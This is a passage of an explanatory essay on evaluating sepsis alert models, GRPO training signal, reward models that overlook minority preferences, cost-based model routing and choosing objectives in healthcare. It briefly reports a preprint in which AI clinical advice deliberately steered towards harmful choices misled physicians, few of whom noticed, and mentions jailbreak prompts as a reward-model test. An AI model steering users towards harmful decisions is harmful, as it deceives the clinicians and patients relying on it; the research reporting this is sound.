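The whole-stay figure includes scores from after patients had met the criteria for sepsis, when a warning could no longer be early. The last row counts only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, blood culture, antibiotics or fluids. About 4.9% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so alerts at that stage were hardly better at identifying it than picking patients at random.

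In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Among patients who had each order, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point and the median blood culture order 46 minutes before. An evaluation that stops when the patient meets the criteria therefore counts many alerts like the one for Q.

Label leakage is probably not the only cause of the fall, because early predictions are harder for any model. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. When they moved the evaluation earlier, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from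 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied on doctors' suspicions, but more than half of that fall could reflect the difficulty of predicting early.

An AUC below 0.5 also doesn't necessarily mean that high scores were a sign of good health. The median sepsis patient met the criteria five hours after admission, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. If the evaluation took the highest score from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to record a high one. The study covered only one medical centre, and experts still disagree about how to define sepsis.

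### Epic's replies and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Tuning the cut-off would change the number of alerts but could not improve the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. More extensive changes might have improved it.

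By the time the 2024 study appeared, Epic had replaced the version it tested. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company released a new version to customers in August 2022. The new version uses many small decision trees instead of one set of fixed weights, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Its labels follow Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ damage around the time of a suspected infection.

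Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. Its AUC on scores from before sepsis began ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. For patients it flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

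This is a large improvement over 0.47, but some of it comes from testing on different patients. The new study included emergency department visits, and the old version's AUC reached 0.84 in that study. The new version still did better than the old one at all four health systems, including before clinicians recognised sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the scores, so alerts could not influence their orders. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and it did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it was 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. In their discussion, they write that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition, which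 is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

The overall AUC also overstates how well the model performs on sicker patients. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without hospital admission, and these patients are relatively easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores in the first hour if a complete blood count isn't available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, that had no usable score in time. In Michigan, where they excluded 30%, a cut-off that found 60% of the remaining cases would have found only about 42% of all cases.

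Hospitals have also been slow to switch. According to figures Epic gave the researchers, 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 were still using the original.

### Counting alerts instead of patients

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of judging the new version on the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. When they used each patient's peak score, the AUC was 0.86. They then checked every hour whether a high score in the previous two hours predicted that sepsis would begin in the next eight. On average, the AUC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

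The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. A patient who sets off five false alerts and then a true one counts as a success under the peak-score method, but the nurse must handle all six. The hospitals in this study used Epic's general version, without local training, which may partly explain the low figure. Dutta and colleagues, who trained the model locally, found an AUC of 0.84 for predictions of sepsis within eight hours.

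Hospitals often let staff mute repeated alerts. This reduces the burden on staff, but it can also hide new warnings about a patient who has already set off a false alarm. If a harmless fever sets off an alert at 8:00 and the patient develops sepsis at 15:00, an eight-hour mute hides the sepsis warning until 16:00. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53.

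An alert that comes before the official onset of sepsis may still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. The median warning in Dutta and colleagues' study was 3.4 hours, at a cut-off that balanced missed cases against false alarms. Clinicians reading a prepared case may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

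### Evidence that alerts help patients

The best-designed evidence for Epic's alerts is a randomised study of the original version at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Adults who came to the emergency department received either standard sepsis care or the same care with alerts to their doctors and pharmacists. When staff could see the alert, flagged patients received antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

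Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, argued that studies of the score in isolation do not reflect how hospitals would use it. This is a fair objection to assuming that an alert is no longer useful once a doctor first suspects sepsis. A doctor may order a lactate test at 14:00 and wait for the result before giving antibiotics, and an alert to the pharmacist at 15:00 could still save time. But the trial tested the alert together with the staff's response in one emergency department. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in how quickly patients received antibiotics.

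Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review that the original model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). That figure comes from a study comparing patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that staff may have begun to record milder cases.

For example, if 20 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die, the odds of death are 20 to 80. If the hospital then records 63 milder cases who all survive, the odds fall by 44%, to 20 to 143, although the same number of people have died. Such a large increase in recorded cases seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

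Johns Hopkins University makes stronger claims about survival for its Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports the university's statement that the system has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. Adams and colleagues published a prospective study of patient outcomes in 2022, after several sites had introduced the system. Unless such studies assign alerts at random, other changes in care or differences between patients may explain some of the benefit.

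Bayesian Health (2026), which sells the system, announced in May that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it, and describes it as the first cleared device to flag sepsis before a clinician suspects it. In September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an additional payment for the device. These decisions will make the system easier for hospitals to adopt, but neither is a new measurement of how many lives it saves.

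### Choosing which predictions to count

An evaluation should count a prediction only if it came early enough to change the patient's care. The cutoff therefore depends on what the hospital wants the alert to change. If the aim is to find patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, the evaluation should stop counting at the first test order. If the aim is to speed up antibiotics, it can count alerts until a nurse gives the first dose. Q's 15:00 alert came too late for the first aim but could count for the second if Q had not yet received antibiotics.

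The hospital should also report how many late-treated patients the model flagged in time, because patients who received prompt care can otherwise dominate the results. But medical records don't identify some of the patients who matter most. In their study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody recognises R's illness, R is recorded as not having sepsis, and the model's low score counts as correct.

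A hospital can avoid this problem by showing alerts for a random half of its patients and comparing deaths from all causes in the two halves. Nobody then has to decide who had sepsis or what a doctor would have done without the alert. The trial would have to be very large, since only 0.4% to 1.6% of all patients at the four health systems died in hospital.

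## Language models trained on average reward and routed by cost

A sepsis model gives each patient a number, which a hospital can later compare with what happened. A language model writes text, so its developers need a way to score the text before they can train the model to score well. A company with several trained models also has to decide which one answers each question. Both the scoring and the choice of model usually depend on an average.

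### Problems the model never solves

A program can check the answers to some training problems, such as maths exercises. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts these problems, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A popular version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt each problem several times and compares every attempt with the others in its group. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly an attempt changes the model:

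advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

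*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of an advantage depends only on how many attempts succeeded and failed, not on what the model wrote. The right answers have the most combined weight when half of the attempts succeed.

A problem that the model solves occasionally can also produce no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

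| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance that eight attempts give any signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.2% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0% | 0% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define a middle range of difficulty, with success rates from 20% to 80%, in which training reliably gets a signal. Losing the signal from easier problems matters little because the model can already solve them, but training also loses the signal from harder problems, where the model has most to learn.

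*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real group of eight failed attempts. Four reached the length limit without using the available code interpreter, and a fifth reached it after one failed call. The other three ran code until they had no turns left and then settled on a faulty program. A human tutor would correct these mistakes in different ways, but GRPO gave all eight attempts an advantage of zero.

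Groups in which every attempt fails are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and all 16 failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that removes these groups by discarding every problem on which all attempts fail or all succeed, and drawing new problems until the batch is full. The researchers said they were mainly concerned about problems the model always solved, which became more common during training. Groups with no signal shrink the average change to the model and make it noisier, so the researchers wanted every problem in the batch to contribute.

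Adding the filter raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, from 42% to 50%. Four other changes had already raised it from 30% under ordinary GRPO. With the filter, the model had to generate more answers, but total training time hardly changed because it needed fewer training steps.

The hardest problems already provided no signal, so the filter lost none by removing them. It replaced them with problems of middling difficulty. A discarded problem can also return in a later batch, when the model may be able to solve it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) still argues that the filter biases training towards a narrow band of difficulty and may limit progress on problems just beyond the model's reach. The rise from 42% to 50% can't show whether this is right, because an average score doesn't show which problems the model got better at solving.

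*Reinforce-Ada* gives harder problems more attempts. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, going from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of a training signal (at least one correct answer) from about 8% to 47%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead gives extra weight to rare correct answers. Neither approach helps with a problem that the model can't solve at all.

Several methods try to learn from problems where every attempt fails. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model just enough of the beginning of a known solution to make success feasible. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made a substantial share of the rest usable for training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* reweights wrong answers according to the model's confidence. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* gives a teacher version of the model lessons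 drawn from the failures, and the teacher then guides the model's training.

Whole tasks can also lose their training signal. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), when a model trains on several tasks at once, the share of groups with no signal varies drastically between them. The paper describes MT-GRPO, a method that shifts training effort between tasks to correct this and substantially improves performance on the worst-performing task.

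Discarding failed problems avoids wasting computing time on those that are impossible or have a wrong answer in the answer key. This is a good reason to limit the effort spent on failed problems. But the filter doesn't distinguish an impossible problem from one the model solves 1% of the time, which also produces eight failures in 92% of groups.

The evidence that losing this signal harms the finished model is weaker than the evidence that the signal is lost. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. But a weaker model fails more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal made the model worse. Much of this research uses maths exercises, where a hard problem isn't necessarily an important one. None of these studies links problems the model failed in training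 to bad answers that users later received.

### One score for people who disagree

No program can check whether a piece of advice is helpful, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They use the replies to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The standard formula for fitting the scores, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

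P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u is an answer's score. Two answers with equal scores each win half of the comparisons, and an answer that scores 1.39 higher than another wins 80% of them.

The formula gives an answer the same score no matter who judges it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data "hidden context", such as who made each choice. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is essentially the average share of comparisons it wins against the other possible answers.

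Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and the chatbot has three possible replies. The usefulness ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

| Reply | Usefulness to high-income students | Usefulness to low-income students | Average usefulness | Comparisons won |
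|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 90% |
| List of deadlines | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 40% |
| Pell Grant information | 8 | 10 | 8.4 | 20% |

The grant information has the highest average usefulness but wins the fewest comparisons, so the reward model ranks it last. Training then favours essay advice, which is 2 points better than the grant information for each high-income student and 9 points worse for each low-income student. Even if the grant information were worth 1,000 points to low-income students, they would make the same choices, so the ranking would not change.

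The reward model could rank essay advice first even if most users were low-income students. If they made up 60% of users, the grant information would win 60% of its comparisons with each of the other replies. But essay advice would win 40% of its comparisons with the grant information and all of those with the list of deadlines, an average of 70%. The grant information would rank first only if low-income students made up more than two-thirds of users.

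The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that preference learning ranks answers by average usefulness when the disagreement follows the same random pattern for every answer. It gets the ranking wrong when one answer matters far more to some people than to others. They prove that in general no method can reliably recover average usefulness from comparisons alone.

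Developers could ask people for ratings instead, which would recover the average. But a small group with extreme views could then influence the result heavily, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. People can also easily exaggerate their ratings, although they can gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count too.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting the group that an answer serves worst. The method alternates between sorting people into groups by their choices and fitting a separate reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest group's reward. In the college example, the worst-served group gets 1 from essay advice, 0 from the deadlines and 8 from the grant information, so the method would choose the grant information.

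They also prove that a single reward model imposes a minimum loss on a distinctive group. This minimum is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the population, so other things being equal, it is four times as large for a group of 20% as for a group of 80%. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A language model trained on a single reward produced very positive text but did not keep it short.

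A method that compares rewards across groups needs those rewards to be on the same scale. Preference comparisons can show that low-income students prefer the grant information, but not how much they value it relative to how much another group values essay advice. If one group's reward model happens to produce low numbers, the method may protect that group even though another needs more help.

Another remedy, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a range of scores for each answer and judges it by the low end. They tested it on comparisons in which some people had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model's data didn't show which instruction each person had followed. They then tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

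| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred on jailbreak prompts | More helpful answer identified on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the preference for harmful answers by nearly half compared with the standard model, but lowered helpfulness by 2 points. The improvement came entirely from using the low end, since judging by the average of the same range did worse than the standard model. The "groups" in this test were people following two different instructions, so it gives only indirect evidence about low-income students or other minorities.

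Another approach gives each group its own reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds one for each country. It removes comparisons on which the country's judges agree with a global model, but it also gives less weight to those on which they disagree most, because these might make the new model too biased. This could weaken the preferences that justify building a separate model for the country.

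Dividing people more finely does not always help. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that smaller groups give less reliable estimates and encourage unsupported assumptions about their members. Fitting a separate model to every user is impractical for the same reason, so methods described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treat each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared patterns.

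Serving most users is a reasonable defence of a single reward model when people have about the same amount at stake. In the example, four students in five get the reply they like best, and giving the grant information instead would be slightly worse for all four. When the stakes differ, the chatbot could give the essay advice and add a sentence about the grant, which would add only a few seconds of reading for most students. A reward model that has learned to mark down any mention of the grant would discourage even that sentence.

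The theory here is stronger than the evidence. The Pell Grant example is hypothetical, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 and a model with 7 billion parameters, both very small by 2026 standards. These studies show that training on a single reward can leave out a minority's preferences, but not how often this happens in the chatbots people use.

### Sending questions to a cheaper model

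Companies that offer several language models often use a router, a program that decides which model will answer each query. A common rule picks the model with the highest value of

predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost

where λ sets how much accuracy the company will give up to save a dollar. If the cheaper model's predicted accuracy is close enough, it gets the query.

Suppose a health website receives 1,000 queries. On 950 of them, a cheap model and a strong model are each right 96% of the time. The other 50 are about drug doses, and the strong model gets 90% of these right while the cheap one gets 50%. Overall, the strong model answers 957 queries correctly and the cheap one 937. Using the cheap model lowers overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points, but all 20 extra errors are about drug doses.

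A router that can't tell the dose questions from other queries predicts a loss of 2 points for every query, and may send them all to the cheap model. A better router would predict a loss of 40 points for the dose questions and send them to the strong model. But better prediction isn't always enough, because the rule counts a wrong dose and a wrong film title as equally bad. If the strong model's advantage were 3 points on doses and 20 points on films, even a perfectly accurate router would give the film questions priority for the strong model. *RADE* (2026) therefore proposes that routers also consider how severe a failure would be, and be able to switch to a stronger model after a weak answer.

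The hardest queries are also at a disadvantage, because using a stronger model on them can raise accuracy only slightly. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of a correct answer as σ(θ − d), where θ is the model's ability, d is the query's difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If a strong model has ability 2 and a cheap one has ability 0, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time at difficulty 1, a gap of 46 points. At difficulty 5, they succeed 4.7% and 0.7% of the time, a gap of only 4 points. A router that maximises accuracy for its budget will therefore spend the money on the moderately hard queries.

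Wang and colleagues also found this pattern in real data. Sending the second-hardest fifth of queries to the expensive model gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth. Queries with short answers also have an advantage, because long answers cost more. Sending the fifth of queries with the shortest answers to the expensive model cost 1.5% as much as sending the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower.

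They then tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 benchmark queries. For comparison, they chose at random between the cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash and the expensive Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that matched each router's cost. No router beat this random choice, and their accuracy was 1.0 to 10.5 points lower, though the smallest gap was within the margin of error. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and more than 400,000 test results, also found that many routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

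The routers mostly assigned queries to models without regard to difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that harder queries always go to more capable models and 0 means no relationship, no router scored above 0.20. The test therefore suggests that routers seldom give the hardest queries priority for strong models, but it gives little evidence that they systematically keep those queries from them.

The loss in accuracy may also be modest. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.6 points below Opus 5 on average and was 96% cheaper. On the hardest quarter of queries, which at least half of the 26 tested models got wrong, it was 7.2 points behind. That gap would account for the whole average difference, as in the drug-dose example. But the margin of error on the gap was 7.6 points, so the two models may have been equally good on the hard queries.

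Wang and colleagues propose rewarding a router for sending hard queries to the stronger model even if neither model can solve them. They argue that users would prefer the more capable model to try, but accept that others may reject this judgement. The judgement seems right when a better attempt is useful in itself, for instance if it gets most of a proof correct. If both answers are equally wrong, the user gains nothing from the more expensive one. Their router gave hard queries more priority but was no more accurate than random choice. The tests used only English benchmark questions, which may differ from what real users ask.

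Some routers rely on the small model's confidence. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues tested this with three pairs of small open models in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026). When half of the queries went to the larger model, routing by confidence beat random routing by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic. On knowledge and reasoning questions, confidence was close to useless for finding errors that the larger model would correct. Even in the most confident fifth of their answers to those questions, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time.

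Routing by confidence also sent different shares of English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu queries to the larger model, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points between languages. English had the smallest share in five of nine tests. On average, 44% of English queries went to the larger model, compared with 51% to 53% for the other languages. Giving every language the same share raised English accuracy by 1.35 points, lowered accuracy in the other languages by about half a point or less, and had little effect on the overall average. English had the highest accuracy under both rules, so the unequal shares partly helped the languages the models handled worst.

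Differences within English can also affect routing. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) examined routers that treat short queries as easy. People learning English often leave out small words, as do speakers of African American English, who may write "when X air" for "when did X air". The paper compared 37,704 sentences by learners with corrected versions. In more than 95% of pairs, both versions went to the same model. In the rest, the learner's sentence went to the weaker model 1,272 times and to the stronger one 474 times.

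Koul then measured whether this made the answers worse and found no significant effect. For the questions in African American English that the router moved to a weaker model, accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 42.3% at the original level. The test questions were all short, though, and a mix of long and short queries might show a larger effect. The models themselves were a bigger problem. The strongest one answered 60.2% of questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English, and correcting the router would not close these gaps.

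A stronger model may not help with the most dangerous errors either. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions. On average, 12.0% of the models made a high-risk error on a question, but more than half did on each of the 15 worst questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, 33 with a high-risk error, so a router could not have fixed the answer by choosing a different one of these models. Giving the models clean evidence to read lowered the average to 2.6%, so for some high-stakes queries a router might do better to look for evidence or refer the user to a doctor.

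Routers can do better than random choice when developers set an explicit limit on errors. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) routed multiple-choice questions between a faster model and one that reasons at length. Its router used 12% to 19% less computation than random routing with the same error rate. But the limit applies to the average error rate, so a router could meet it while making most of its errors on one kind of question.

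The best argument for routing is that it lets more people use these models. At a 96% discount, the same budget pays for 25 times as many answers, and a student or small clinic that can't afford the strongest model may be much better off with a slightly weaker one. Hossen and colleagues measured energy savings of 26% to 63% when a quarter of queries went to the larger model. When half did, the results ranged from a 37% saving to a slight increase in energy use. *RouteNLP* (2026) reports that its system cut running costs by 40% to 85%. None of these studies examined whether companies used the savings to lower their prices or kept the money.

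*RouteNLP* also warns that people whose queries go to cheaper models receive less capable answers. It recommends that organisations tell users which level of model answered and check for patterns across demographic groups. Users could then decide when to request a second answer from the stronger model, for example when asking about a drug dose rather than a film.

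## Ways to choose and test an objective

A user who doubts a cheap model's answer can ask a stronger model, but a hospital with more patients than operating slots has to turn some of them away. The hospital's objective determines which patients it turns away, so it needs a reason to choose that objective over another.

### Four patients and two operations

Suppose a hospital has four patients who are eligible for an operation but can operate on only two. The other two can't have the operation later, and the forecasts in the table are exact. The last column shows under which of four common principles the hospital would choose each patient.

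| Patient | Home | Years left without the operation | Years the operation adds | Wants the operation | Chosen under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | City | 8 | 6 | No | Total benefit; group minimum |
| T | City | 6 | 5 | Yes | Total benefit; individual preference |
| U | City | 1 | 1 | Yes | Worst-off first |
| V | Countryside | 4 | 3 | Yes | Worst-off first; group minimum; individual preference |

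Maximising total benefit means operating on S and T, which adds 11 years, more than any other pair. This rule treats a year of life as worth the same whoever lives it. A person with an equal chance of being any of the four would expect to gain 2.75 years under it, but only 1 year if the hospital put the worst-off first. However, the rule gives U no priority for being closest to death, so next month the hospital would again pass over U for any two patients who each stood to gain more than a year.

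Putting the worst-off first means operating on U and V. An extra year plausibly matters more to someone with one year left than to someone with eight, and U has the strongest complaint if the hospital refuses. But this choice gives up 7 of the 11 years that two operations could add. A strict version sets no limit on that loss, since it would still choose U if the operation added only a week. Worst-group training applies the same strict rule to a model's errors. A softer version could rank patients by the percentage increase in their remaining years. The increase is 100% for U, 83% for T and 75% for each of the others, so U and T get the operations and gain 6 years in total.

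A hospital could instead guarantee each area one place and then choose the patients who would gain the most. This selects S and V and adds 9 years. Without a guarantee, country patients might lose to city patients every month. The guarantee also gives some protection to people like patient F in the clinic example, whose records are too thin for a good forecast. But T loses five years so that V can gain three. Someone also has to decide which groups get a guarantee. A guarantee for each area does nothing for U, and with only two places the hospital could not guarantee one to each of three groups.

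None of these rules accounts for what the patients want. Perhaps S would rather have eight years without the side effects of surgery than fourteen with them. In the Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), physicians argue that for many common conditions the evidence doesn't favour a single treatment, so the doctor should ask the patient, "What matters most to you?" They describe a retired teacher who was frightened because an AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those aims better. The Los Angeles Times' *AI models are the good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) makes the same point about early prostate cancer, where surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring have different long-term effects on urinary,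 sexual and bowel function.

S's preference determines what S should have, but three people still want the two available operations. The hospital needs another principle to choose between them, and ranking them by years gained selects T and V, for a total of 8 years. Preferences also depend on circumstances. A patient who can't afford six weeks off work may decline an operation they would accept if they had sick pay.

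### Wachter's dilemma

Everyone in the example can see that there are only two operations, but a shortage of money is easier to overlook when one doctor is treating one patient. In *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, Wachter (2026) argues that AI tools which advise doctors will have to take a position on whether to consider cost, which he calls "a values choice, not a technical one". If a tool recommends the best care for every individual whatever the price, it pushes the health system towards bankruptcy. If it defaults to cost-effectiveness, he expects talk of "AI death panels" within a week.

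His clearest example is an imaginary Alzheimer's drug that slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. A tool configured to recommend anything that might help the patient would recommend it every time. Treating 100,000 patients would cost $25 billion a year.

Wachter also describes a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no warning signs, for whom guidelines advise against an MRI scan. A tool tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits or to bring in revenue might recommend one anyway. This case differs from the drug because the scan is more likely to raise a false alarm than to find anything useful. Skipping it is both cheaper and better for the patient, so there is no dilemma, as there would be if the expensive option helped.

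Some evidence supports the fear about cost. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports a study in which 20 general-purpose language models wrote care plans from 200 sets of clinical notes. At Medicare prices, the plans cost an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Telling the models to save money lowered the cost but did not remove the excess. Not all of the extra care was waste, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The models also had only the notes, whereas the physicians had seen the patients.

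The predicted revolt is plausible. A House committee voted to block funding for Medicare's WISeR pilot within six months of its launch, even though the pilot covers only a short list of treatments.

According to Owens and Bettelheim, Wachter's answer is transparency. The tool would show the clinician several recommendations and the trade-offs of each. For the man with back pain, these might be waiting a few weeks, starting physical therapy or having a scan now, each with its cost, likely benefit and chance of a false alarm.

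This would suit patient S very well, but it may not solve the problem of cost. Unless somebody sets a limit, showing the price only tells people what they are spending. A driver who chooses the toll road pays the toll, but an insured patient who chooses the $250,000 drug passes most of the bill to other people, and may reasonably take the drug even if it helps only a little.

*How the waste in healthcare drives the U.S. debt* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) claims that coordinated care and respect for patients' preferences can cut spending by 30% to 40% with no loss of quality, citing the Mayo Clinic and Intermountain Healthcare. If well-informed patients often choose less treatment, Wachter's proposal might save money even if it sets no limit. But this is an opinion article, and its estimate combines two changes, so it doesn't show how much respecting preferences alone would save. The claim also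 concerns choices between treatments of similar value, and the choice about the Alzheimer's drug isn't one of those.

Another difficulty is that the tool's designer still selects the options and writes their descriptions. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, that gave 225 physicians written cases with AI advice. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. A list of three options would probably make steering harder to notice, because clinicians would feel they had chosen freely. Showing the trade-offs is still better than showing one answer, provided someone independent checks the list.

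### Ends that become defaults

In an October 2026 Aeon essay, philosopher Sasha Mudd made a broader argument about who sets such objectives. She traces much of AI research to David Hume's view that reason finds the means to ends it did not set, according to Neely's *Boards ask how a model performs* (2026). Immanuel Kant thought reason could also judge the ends. Mudd explains that for Kant this includes asking whether pursuing an end treats other people as persons or as mere tools (quoted in *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason*, Science and Culture Today, 2026).

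Mudd argues that if people define intelligence as optimisation, the choice of which ends are worth pursuing is left to whoever controls the objective. Ends that nobody debates, such as profit, speed and engagement, are then "smuggled in as architecture" and become defaults, even when they "cannot be justified openly".

Downes (2026), in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, admires the essay but disagrees with it, and notes that it leaves out Hume's account of a moral sense. That omission matters for the philosophy, since a follower of Hume can also condemn an objective that harms people. It matters less for the claim about defaults, which doesn't depend on whether people condemn an objective through reason or feeling. The five-year horizon of the UK liver score is a good example of such a default, because the developers used the data they had.

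Debate does not always expose a poor objective, though. Actuaries openly compared health algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and cost remained the objective because everyone involved regarded it as the thing to predict. The result of a debate depends heavily on who takes part and what questions they are asked.

### Asking people what heart transplants should achieve

A debate about values also has to produce something a program can use. In the United States, officials recently adopted a points system for allocating lungs and are considering one for hearts. To help set the points, they showed participants pairs of patient attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and asked which should matter more, all else being equal.

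Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone may want patients with blood type O to have a fair chance, because they can receive only type O hearts. But they can't know how many points would achieve this, or how many other patients would die as a result. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the overall results of two allocation systems, then used a program to find a policy that would produce the preferred results.

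The study used six objectives, chosen with clinical experts. It assumed that each participant values a set of results as a weighted sum of the objectives, with each objective scaled from 0 to 1 and fixed weights that sum to 1. Participants saw two invented sets of results side by side and either chose the one they preferred or said the two were too close to call.

An example with two objectives shows how the weights can be inferred from a participant's answers. Suppose one system scores 0.8 on life years and 0.6 on survival, and a second scores 0.6 on life years and 0.8 on survival. A participant who prefers the first must give life years a weight above 0.5. The next question compares the second system with a third, which scores 1 on life years and 0 on survival. If the participant prefers the second system, the weight must be below about 0.67, so the two answers together place it between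 0.5 and 0.67.

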